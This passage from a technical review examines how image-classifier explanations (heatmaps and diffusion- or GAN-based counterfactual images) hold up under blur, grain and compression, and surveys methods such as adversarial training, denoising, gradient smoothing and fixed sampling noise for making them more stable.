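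The gradient result is probably the study's most relevant one for counterfactual images, because DiME computes its first step from the gradient at the photograph itself. If contrast loss rearranges the fine detail of that gradient, it may also change the first step. But a generator can filter out much fine detail, so the finished edit may change less than the gradient does.

### A floor under the similarity scores

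Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, though Grad-CAM++'s highlighted regions moved less under natural noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. On skin photographs and ResNet-50, its heatmap similarity was 0.62 under reduced contrast, 0.61 under compression and 0.61 under speckle, although accuracy ranged from 90% to 73%. Similarity was also 0.62 under an adversarial perturbation designed to change the heatmap. The L2 distances varied just as little, from 9.49 to 9.60.

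Four such different disturbances are unlikely to do the same amount of damage. Much of the difference more likely comes from SmoothGrad's own random numbers, in which case two maps of the same clean image would differ by nearly as much. SmoothGrad could then be even more stable than it scored, or too noisy for the test to detect changes. Running it twice on each clean image would show which. The same caution applies to diffusion-based counterfactual images.

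The best method also depended on which of the three metrics was used. On natural noise, Grad-CAM++ usually did best on SSIM and the agreement score, and SmoothGrad on L2 distance. L2 distance depends partly on how much of the image a map highlights. Two sparse maps are mostly near zero, so the distance between them can be small even if they highlight different spots, while two broad maps that overlap imperfectly may be much further apart. Comparing one method under several kinds of noise is therefore safer than comparing methods with each other.

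The adversarial test can be compared directly with the tests of realistic noise because it used the same networks and metrics on 100 images per method. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255, too little to see, and aimed to keep the predicted class unchanged. It lowered the similarity of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM++ maps of skin to 0.53, while JPEG compression lowered it only to 0.78, even though the compression reduced the network's accuracy by 14 points. A heatmap's response to an adversarial attack is therefore a poor estimate of its response to heavy JPEG compression.

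### Blur and shifts in colour

In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) tested blur, which was not among those corruptions. They blurred everyday photographs, shifted their colours and turned day gradually into night. They then measured the correlation between pixel values in the Grad-CAM map of each altered photograph and the map that an ordinary network gave for the clean one. They call this correlation "faithfulness", but it measures stability. They acknowledge that the map of a blurred photograph shows what is important to the network's output for that photograph.

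One example shows a man with a fish. The table gives the network's confidence in "fish" and the correlation with the clean map as the blur widens. Blur width is in pixels, and the photographs are at most 1,000 pixels across.

| Blur width | Ordinary network, confidence | Ordinary network, correlation | Fine-tuned on blur, confidence | Fine-tuned on blur, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
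| 8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.39 | −0.31 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

In the ordinary network, the map had already moved somewhat at a width of 8, although confidence had barely changed. Both collapsed at 16. Fine-tuning on blurred photographs restored the confidence at 16 but not the map, which highlighted the wrong parts of the photograph even though the answer was right. The table covers only one photograph, which Zhang and colleagues may have chosen because it was striking.

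Their larger tests gave similar results. On blurred photographs from wearable cameras, fine-tuning improved the maps' similarity to the clean ones by less than 44%, while a network trained specifically to reproduce the clean maps improved it by up to 229%. With shifted colours, the fine-tuned network classified about as well as the ordinary one, but its maps were less like the clean ones. A network can thus recover its accuracy on degraded images without recovering its earlier explanations. It may not need to recover them, since different parts of an image may be more useful for recognising a fish when the image is blurred.

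In a captioning task, the maps had little in common with the maps for clean images, even at a blur width of 1. The networks also wrote poor captions at every level of blur, so their maps may have been unreliable even without blur.

The results of the two heatmap studies can't be compared on one scale, because the studies used different metrics and had almost no types of noise in common. The most similar corruptions are reduced contrast in one study and shifted colour in the other, both of which leave edges in place. Shifted colour disturbed both the maps and the classification less than blur did. Reduced contrast was also milder than compression for the convolutional networks in the table above, but not for ViT. The strength of each corruption was somewhat arbitrary, so a stronger colour shift might have done more harm than a weaker blur.

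### Explanations that cannot fail after the prediction

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "has wheels", and then computes the class from those scores alone. Noise therefore can't change the class without changing at least one concept score, but it can shift the scores a little, or change their ranking, without changing the class. This means the explanation fails before the prediction or at the same time.

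Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that their version is more robust to corrupted images than comparable models. It places images and concepts in a curved space where each concept is a cone, with general concepts such as "animal" enclosing specific ones such as "dog". The score of a concept is

max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is. Suppose η is 1. A concept with a ratio φ/ω of 1.3 scores 0, and if noise lowers the ratio to 1.2, it still scores 0. In a model without this cut-off, every small change in an angle would alter a score. The cut-off may therefore contribute to the robustness that Uyterlinde and colleagues report, though it has a cost for concepts near the edge. If noise raises a ratio from 0.95 to 1.05, the concept disappears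 from the explanation.

The model also classified clean images more accurately than a standard concept model built on the same image encoder (72.2% against 69.5% on CIFAR-100). But high accuracy on clean or corrupted images would not show that the concepts stay the same. The model could still classify a corrupted image of a truck correctly while its explanation changed from "has wheels" to "has headlights".

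### People's judgements of heatmaps for blurred photographs

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate their heatmaps, which gives the best evidence here on whether readers notice the damage. They recruited 36 people online, of whom 32 passed a screening test. Each participant saw ten labelled photographs, such as a church, a fish or a garbage truck. They first marked the most important parts of the sharp photograph on a 5-by-5 grid. Then they saw the photograph with no blur, weak blur (a width of 16) or strong blur (32), beside three heatmaps in random order. They rated how well each heatmap represented the label on a scale from 1 to 10.

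For blurred photographs, the heatmaps made from the sharp photograph (the clean maps) got an average rating of 7.83. Those from an ordinary network looking at the blurred photograph averaged between 3.05 and 4.98, depending on the blur, and those from the network trained to reproduce clean maps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21. The result was similar when the heatmaps were compared with the grid cells that people had marked, a measure that didn't use ratings. The ordinary network's maps matched those cells 21% to 44% as well as the clean maps did, and the specially trained network's maps matched them 69% to 79% as well.

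People could also see the deterioration that the metrics had measured. One participant wrote that the ordinary network's map "doesn't show anything but blackness". In a second study, people also did better on a task with the specially trained network's maps and found them more helpful.

However, the participants were judging whether a map fitted the label, having already seen the sharp photograph, and could not tell what the network had used. In the example of the man with the fish, the ordinary network's map of the blurred photograph highlighted the man. People often pose with fish they have caught, so a network trained on such pictures could well have learned that a man in that pose means "fish". The map would then be faithful to the network, but a participant looking for the fish would still have rated it badly.

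## Ways to make counterfactual images more stable

An engineer can make the edits for sharp and grainy versions of a photograph more similar by changing the classifier, the photograph or the generator. Researchers designed most of these methods for other purposes, mainly to keep adversarial perturbations out of counterfactual images or to make the images more realistic. A good score on those criteria isn't evidence that a method works on grainy or blurry photographs, so any benefit for noisy photographs usually has to be inferred from how the method works.

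### Training the classifier on altered images

The most obvious remedy is to train the classifier on corrupted images. Each training step takes an image x with true class y, applies a random corruption c, and adjusts the classifier f to reduce the loss L(f(c(x)), y). Noise should then change the predicted class of fewer photographs, so fewer explanations will explain a different prediction from the one made on the clean image. Training also shapes the gradient that many generators follow, including at noisy images. The evaluation of diffusion guidance by Väth and colleagues supports this for sampling noise.

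But the loss depends only on how well the classifier predicts the correct class. A classifier could minimise it while using the digit in sharp photographs and the house behind the sign in blurred ones. Something like this happened in the heatmap study by Zhang and colleagues, where fine-tuning on blur restored the network's confidence in "fish" but not its original heatmap. Training on corrupted images therefore seems more likely to stabilise decisions than explanations. It also may not help with other kinds of noise. Baek and colleagues found that gains on simulated corruption did not carry over to their camera images.

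Adversarial training uses the worst nearby image instead of a random corruption:

min_f E [ max_{‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε} L(f(z), y) ]

For each training image x, adversarial training first looks for the image z within distance ε of x that the classifier gets most wrong. It searches by taking several steps along the gradient of the loss, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the classifier to label z correctly. After enough training, faint perturbations rarely change the decision, and the changes that do raise the classifier's score for "80" tend to look like parts of an 8.

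Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used this property to make counterfactual images without a generator. They changed the pixels directly to maximise the target class's score, keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. Recognisable features of the target class appeared when the classifier was robust, whereas an ordinary classifier immediately became very confident in images that had gained only fine, meaningless patterns.

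RATIO also trains the classifier on images unrelated to any of the classes. It searches near each one for the image whose class scores are furthest from equal, then trains the classifier to score all classes equally on that image, which means 0.1 each for ten classes. High confidence should then require actual features of a class. On unrelated images, the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 62% after ordinary training, 55% after adversarial training with ε = 0.25, and 34% with RATIO at the same ε.

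The table gives accuracy on clean images and, after the slash, under attacks of length up to 0.5.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 97.3% / 0.9% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0% / 65.0% | 75.8% / 37.3% | 96.7% / 63.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8% / 70.4% | 70.6% / 43.2% | 94.4% / 68.1% |
| RATIO, ε = 0.25 | 93.5% / 70.5% | 74.4% / 42.4% | 96.8% / 64.8% |
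| RATIO, ε = 0.5 | 91.1% / 73.3% | 69.2% / 45.6% | 94.3% / 68.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on photographs of house numbers at ε = 0.25, but by about six or seven points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A road-sign classifier might therefore lose little accuracy.

These figures measure robustness to adversarial perturbations rather than to grain. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so independent grain with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, more than five times the attacks' length of 0.5. But if the classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of those values, the grain typically moves the score only a tenth as much as the worst attack does, so adversarial training could well help with grain. A change in exposure that raises every value by 0.05 has the same length as the grain, but its effects on the score may add up instead of cancelling,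 so robustness to attacks of length 0.5 doesn't show that the classifier is robust to that change.

An engineer who keeps the existing classifier can still use a robust one as a guide, as DVCE does with cone projection, but the images may then explain the guide instead of the classifier. When Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, removed the explained classifier from DVCE and kept only the robust one, the images still looked very similar to DVCE's usual output. They compared only a handful of examples, but the result fits the earlier finding that cone projection can produce a convincing leopard for an untrained network. Such a method might make the same edit to two photographs simply because the guide is stable, even if noise has changed how the classifier in use behaves.

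### Calibrated confidence

A search for a counterfactual image favors changes that raise the classifier's score for the target class, whether or not that score is reliable. If the classifier is overconfident about unusual images, irrelevant changes can be enough to reach the target class. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli et al., 2022) therefore includes the classifier's uncertainty in the search.

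Thiagarajan and colleagues' method, TraCE, has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a chest X-ray into a code of 100 numbers. A classifier trained on these codes outputs the probability of disease and an interval expressing its uncertainty. Training calibrates the intervals, so that a 90% interval should contain the right value about 90% of the time. A search then changes the code, balancing closeness to the original against the target class and the uncertainty. When they gradually reduced the weight on closeness, healthy lungs became cloudier as the predicted probability of disease rose, and the changes stayed mostly within the chest. They report that TraCE beat several existing methods.

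Calibration might help with noise if it made the search avoid regions where grain had made the classifier unreliable. However, none of the five metrics in the paper compares the counterfactual of a clean X-ray with that of a noisy one. One of them, sparsity, counts every pixel that changed at all, so an autoencoder that smoothed away faint grain would get almost the worst possible score whatever it did to the lungs. Calibration on clean X-rays may also fail on noisy ones, so a hospital would need labelled noisy X-rays to check the intervals. TraCE also can't explain a classifier that a hospital already uses on the X-rays themselves, because it needs one built to work on the autoencoder's codes.

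### Denoising the photograph first

Denoising a photograph before explaining it requires no new classifier. The engineer runs a denoiser D on the grainy photograph x and gives D(x) to the generator. If D removed all the grain and nothing else, D(x) would be identical to the sharp photograph, and the generator would produce the same counterfactual image for both when using the same random numbers.

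However, the classifier made its decision about x, not the denoised copy D(x). Suppose it outputs "80" for the grainy photograph of a 30 sign because most 80 signs in its training data were grainy, but outputs "30" for the denoised copy. The engineer would get a good explanation of the correct output for D(x), but not of the mistake on x, because denoising would have removed the grain that caused it.

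Small changes like these can strongly affect a classifier, as they did when Nguyen's generator translated retinal images to the other class and back. That generator wasn't a denoiser, but the result shows why the engineer shouldn't assume that the classifier responds to a cleaned image as it does to the original.

A safer procedure uses the denoised copy only to find the edit:

1. Check that the classifier gives x and D(x) the same class and similar scores.
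2. Find an edit e that moves D(x) into the target class.
3. Add e to the original photograph and check that the classifier assigns x + e to the target class as well.

The last step adds the grain back to the counterfactual image, so comparing it with the original shows only the edit. For a blurred photograph, the engineer would have to blur the edit e by the same amount before adding it. The procedure can still miss a change in what the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on the house in the blurred photograph and the digit in the sharpened one, closing the 3 might happen to change its output for both.

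A weak denoiser leaves grain behind, while a strong one may remove the narrow gaps in a digit 3. If a camera denoises every photograph before classification, these problems are not a reason to avoid D(x), because D(x) is the image the classifier received.

### Smoothing the gradient

Many generators follow the classifier's gradient, which can change abruptly between two similar images. For example, the made-up score x + 0.1 sin(50x) rises overall, but its slope varies between −4 and 6, and moving x by 0.063 can take it from one extreme to the other. Averaging the slope over nearby points, with Gaussian weights of standard deviation 0.05, gives values between 0.78 and 1.22, so a search that follows the averaged slope moves in the same direction from both extremes.

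SmoothGrad does this averaging directly, over noisy copies of the image. The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) of Bender and colleagues does something similar by training a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs on ordinary images, blends of two images, and adversarially perturbed images. The training uses softened labels, and the second network has smoother activation functions. The search follows the second network's gradient through a diffusion model, which filters out unrealistic changes. After each step, SCE restores the original pixels where little has changed, then checks the real classifier to decide whether to stop.

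Bender and colleagues removed the parts of SCE one at a time and tested each version on synthetic pictures of a square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the square's brightness but had learned to rely on the background. In the table, "copy agrees" is the share of successful images that also changed the decision of a separately trained smooth copy of the classifier. "Errors removed" is the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after a simulated user with perfect knowledge used the explanations to correct the training data.

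| Version | Validity | Copy agrees | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| No smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| No restoring of pixels | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| No forced variety | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Without smoothing, the search almost never reached the target class. Bender and colleagues explain that it gets stuck on flat parts of the classifier's response or in small dips. The last column is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge that resembles the network used in the search. But these pictures are much simpler than photographs. On the smiling task, SCE reached the target class in only 81% of cases, compared with at least 99% for three other methods, so following a smooth copy of the classifier can also fail to change the real classifier's decision.

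*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) applies the same idea to large pretrained generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, which avoids training a generator for each dataset. It also tests different gradients on a blond-hair classifier, which helps separate the effect of smoothing from that of the choice of judge.

| Gradient used in the search | Smooth copy agrees |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 44.4% |
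| Original classifier, averaged by SmoothGrad | 80.0% |
| Smooth copy | 86.7% |

The classifier used to judge the results was smooth and trained like the copy used in the search, so the comparison favours the method in the last row. SmoothGrad uses only the original classifier, so its gain of almost 36 points is better evidence that averaging itself helps. It also doesn't require training another network, though it needs many gradients per step.

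Zeid and Bender say their method avoids the "high-frequency noise" of the original classifier, by which they mean irregular gradients rather than noise in the image. The main experiments on both methods added no realistic noise to the images being explained. Smoothing should help most when grain changes the photograph only slightly but the classifier's gradients are irregular in that range, as in the one-variable example. It can't undo a large coordinated change such as heavy blur.

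Smoothing can also hide a real sensitivity to noise. Suppose faint grain raises the classifier's "80" score. A copy trained to ignore small perturbations will probably respond less to grain, so the search is unlikely to add or remove it. The edit would be more stable but would leave out the effect of grain, which the engineer needs to know about.

SCE might also improve stability by producing several different counterfactuals. After making each one, it blocks the changes already used and searches for another. Suppose the sharp photograph gets a closed digit first and a darker rim second, and the grainy one gets them in reverse order. The two sets are the same, although comparing only the first counterfactuals would suggest that the explanation had changed completely. This is a practical version of Leofante and Potyka's proposal to return diverse sets. But each counterfactual depends on the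 ones before it, so a small difference in the first could spread to the second.

### Filtering the gradient by consensus

Schrodi and colleagues also found that following an ordinary classifier's gradient produced blurry and unrealistic images. Their method, LDCE, works with latent codes and filters the gradient instead of smoothing it. The filter relies on what the diffusion model has learned about the target class.

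At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise in the current code twice, once with the target class (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u). The difference, ε_c − ε_u, gives the direction in which the diffusion model would change the code to make it look more like the target class. In every cell of the latent grid, LDCE compares this direction with that of the classifier's gradient and sets the classifier's contribution to zero if the angle between them exceeds a threshold. It leaves the classifier's direction unchanged in the remaining cells. Unlike cone projection, this filter can therefore remove parts of the classifier's signal but can't add new ones.

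On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered validity from 98.4% to 83.1%. With a text-controlled diffusion model, it improved FID from 38.0 to 21.0 and lowered validity from 98.5% to 84.4%.

Some of the lost cases may be the ones the engineer wants to see. If the classifier treats grain as evidence for "80" but the diffusion model doesn't associate 80 signs with grain, the two directions will differ and the filter will suppress the classifier's response to grain. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest making several counterfactual images with different random numbers, since a feature suppressed in one may survive in another. That seems less likely to work for grain, because the mismatch between the two models would be the same each time. Running LDCE with and without the filter would be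 more informative. If only the unfiltered search reaches the target class, the classifier is probably responding to something that the diffusion model doesn't associate with that class.

The filtered images can still give accurate information about a classifier. LDCE's edits suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassified young bald eagles because they lacked white heads. Schrodi and colleagues then collected internet photographs of bald eagles without white heads, and the network misclassified 88% of them. In another test, LDCE added glasses when making a face look older. Schrodi and colleagues used a separate image editor to add glasses to young faces, which shifted the classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old". Removing glasses from older faces shifted it by 8.7% towards "young".

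None of the photographs in the main tests had added noise, but the engineer could use the same kind of check for grain. If the edit removes grain, she could add similar grain to sharp photographs of other signs and see whether the scores change. This kind of check would also be useful for SCE-LITE-HQ's finding that a blond-hair classifier associates blue eyes with blond hair, because a generator trained on huge numbers of photographs might add blue eyes along with blond hair on its own, just as it might add sky along with an 8.

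### A smoother path to the target class

The methods above look for a good direction at each step. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) presents PCG, which instead optimises the whole path from the original image to the target class. A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of distance, like the shortest flight route between two cities. PCG measures distance by how much the features inside an adversarially trained network change.

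PCG represents the path by a series of latent codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T. If G(z) is the image that a GAN makes from code z, and h_k gives the features in layer k of the robust network, the energy of the path is proportional to

Σᵢ Σ_k w_k ‖h_k(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − h_k(G(zᵢ))‖²

where w_k corrects for the size of each layer. Squaring penalizes sudden jumps. If a feature has to rise by 10 over five steps, equal steps of 2 contribute 20 to the sum, while one jump of 10 contributes 100.

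The method has two phases. In the first, it fixes z₀ at the code of the original image and z_T at the code of a real image from the target class, then adjusts the codes in between to lower the energy. In the second, it lets z_T change and adds the classification loss, with a weight that grows over time. At intervals it searches the path for images that the classifier assigns to the target class, makes the closest one the new endpoint, and fills in new codes between the others. The path gets shorter until the endpoint is a counterfactual image close to the original.

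Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with REVISE and three other searches over latent codes, using clean images of animals, faces and leaves. On the animals, PCG had the best FID (8.3, against 12.7 for the next best) and the lowest LPIPS distance from the original (0.24 against 0.59), with a validity of 95%. REVISE made smaller changes in the pixels (an L2 distance of 0.73 against 1.14) but much larger ones in the features of a second robust network (2.70 against 0.31). Zaher and colleagues regard REVISE's images as adversarial. The feature comparison favours PCG, because both the second network and the one PCG used were adversarially trained.

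A robust network's features probably change less under faint grain than the pixels do, so the path might also be less sensitive to grain, though the main experiments don't test this. Grain can still shift the starting code z₀, which comes from an ordinary encoder. Zaher and colleagues found that different target images led to different counterfactual images near the original, which they count as useful diversity. An engineer comparing two photographs should therefore use the same target image for both.

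PCG explains an ordinary classifier, but the robust network determines which changes count as large. If grain affects the classifier but not the robust network, the distance measure does not penalize changes to it, and the GAN may be unable to generate grain anyway. The path's initial endpoint is also a real image of the target class, so a convincing result could depend heavily on that image and little on the classifier. Using an untrained classifier would be a good test of this, as it was for cone projection.

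### Fixed sampling noise

FiRe, from Zeng and colleagues, avoids another source of instability in diffusion methods, the changing amount of sampling noise. It mixes the photograph with random noise once, in the ratio 60 to 40, and keeps that noise level throughout. A network predicts a clean image from the mixture, FiRe uses the classifier's gradient on the clean image to change the mixture, and the network predicts again. FiRe stops when the target score reaches 0.85 or after 15 rounds. It keeps resetting the mixture outside the editable area to the original random draw.

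The same network performed much better when the noise level stayed fixed. On a smiling task with clean photographs of faces and no masks, removing noise gradually over 15 steps gave a validity of 90.3% and an FID of 31.5, while keeping the level fixed for 15 steps gave 95.2% and 19.1. The complete method, with masks and early stopping, reached 99.9% and 2.0.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether a clean photograph and its noisy copy get the same edit. Fixing the noise level alone doesn't ensure this, because the two runs begin with different random draws unless the engineer reuses the same one. Suppose the pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the grain has a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same draw, the two mixtures differ by 0.6 times the grain, or about 0.06 per value. With different draws, the sampling noise alone makes them differ by about 0.57, more than nine times as much. Reusing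 the draw takes no extra computation and removes most of this difference, but it can't make either edit more faithful.

The noise level involves a trade-off. The last column of the table gives the share of the mixture's noise variance that would come from such grain. This share is a calculation, not a result from the paper.

| Noise level | Validity | FID | Other attributes changed | Share from grain |
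|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 5.4 | 3.16 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 1.22 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 8.1 | 1.78 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 12.6 | 2.20 | 0.1% |

Higher levels should hide the grain better, but they produced less realistic images and changed more attributes unrelated to smiling.

Grain can still affect FiRe through its masks. FiRe chooses the first editable area from the classifier's gradient on the photograph itself, averaged by SmoothGrad over 20 copies, and this area stays editable in every later round. If grain makes FiRe select a patch of foliage at the start, FiRe can keep changing the mixture there until the last round. A second mask, which FiRe recomputes each round, limits what appears in the final image, so the mistake might not be visible.

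FiRe's speed may be its most useful feature for studying stability. It made 1,000 counterfactual images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. Comparing stability properly requires several runs per photograph at several noise levels, which takes a lot of compute with slow diffusion methods.

### A concept layer inside the diffusion model

In C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, the diffusion model itself learns to recognise concepts. The method therefore doesn't need a separate classifier, which would have to handle sampling noise.

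The denoising network first compresses the noisy image into a set of features. A concept layer estimates from these features whether the image contains concepts such as a smile or blond hair. It then combines the estimates with the features and passes the result to the second half of the network, which predicts the noise to remove. To make a counterfactual image, the user overrides a concept, for example by switching "smile" off, and the network removes noise as if the image contained no smile. A mask computed from gradients during the same pass limits the edit to relevant regions, and an additional term keeps the image close to the original.

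Oueslati and colleagues report that, on benchmarks such as the face collection CelebA, C-VCE's counterfactuals are at least as valid as those from methods with separate noisy-image classifiers, and its edits stay closer to the original image. Neither result measures stability under realistic noise. The concept layer learns from noisy images, but the noise is sampling noise, so its estimates could still be wrong on a blurred photograph. Some connections also carry detail from the first half of the network to the second without passing through the concept layer, so grain could influence the result through them even if every concept estimate stayed the same.

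Named concepts would at least make comparison easy, because the engineer could see whether "closed upper loop" changed for both photographs without subtracting one image from another. But a concept that nobody included, such as "grainy", can't appear in the explanation. The larger problem is that C-VCE explains the predictor inside the diffusion model, so it would replace an engineer's existing road-sign classifier rather than explain it.

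### Larger margins

The engineer can also set any search to go further past the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the sharp photograph an "80" score of 0.02, and the score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of the pixel values. The length of the shortest edit is then proportional to the required change in log-odds. Suppose also that grain shifts the log-odds by 0.5.

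| Required "80" score | Change in log-odds | Length relative to the shortest edit | Effect of grain on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 6% |

A larger margin mainly helps keep the finished counterfactual image in its new class. At a score of 0.99, later noise, such as from saving the image as a JPEG, would have to lower the log-odds by 4.6 to move it back across the boundary. Grain also changes the length of the edit by a smaller percentage, but the absolute difference between the edits to the two photographs stays the same, and the method can still close the digit in one and darken the rim in the other.

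FiRe's results give some idea of the side effects of longer edits. Without early stopping, its validity stayed at 99.9%, but FID worsened from 2.0 to 3.5 and the average number of other attributes changed rose from 1.22 to 1.42. A longer edit isn't always worse for the reader, since the people in Delaney and colleagues' study also made larger changes than most of the automated methods. But their extra changes were to recognisable features, whereas a search that only has to raise a score may change anything the classifier responds to.
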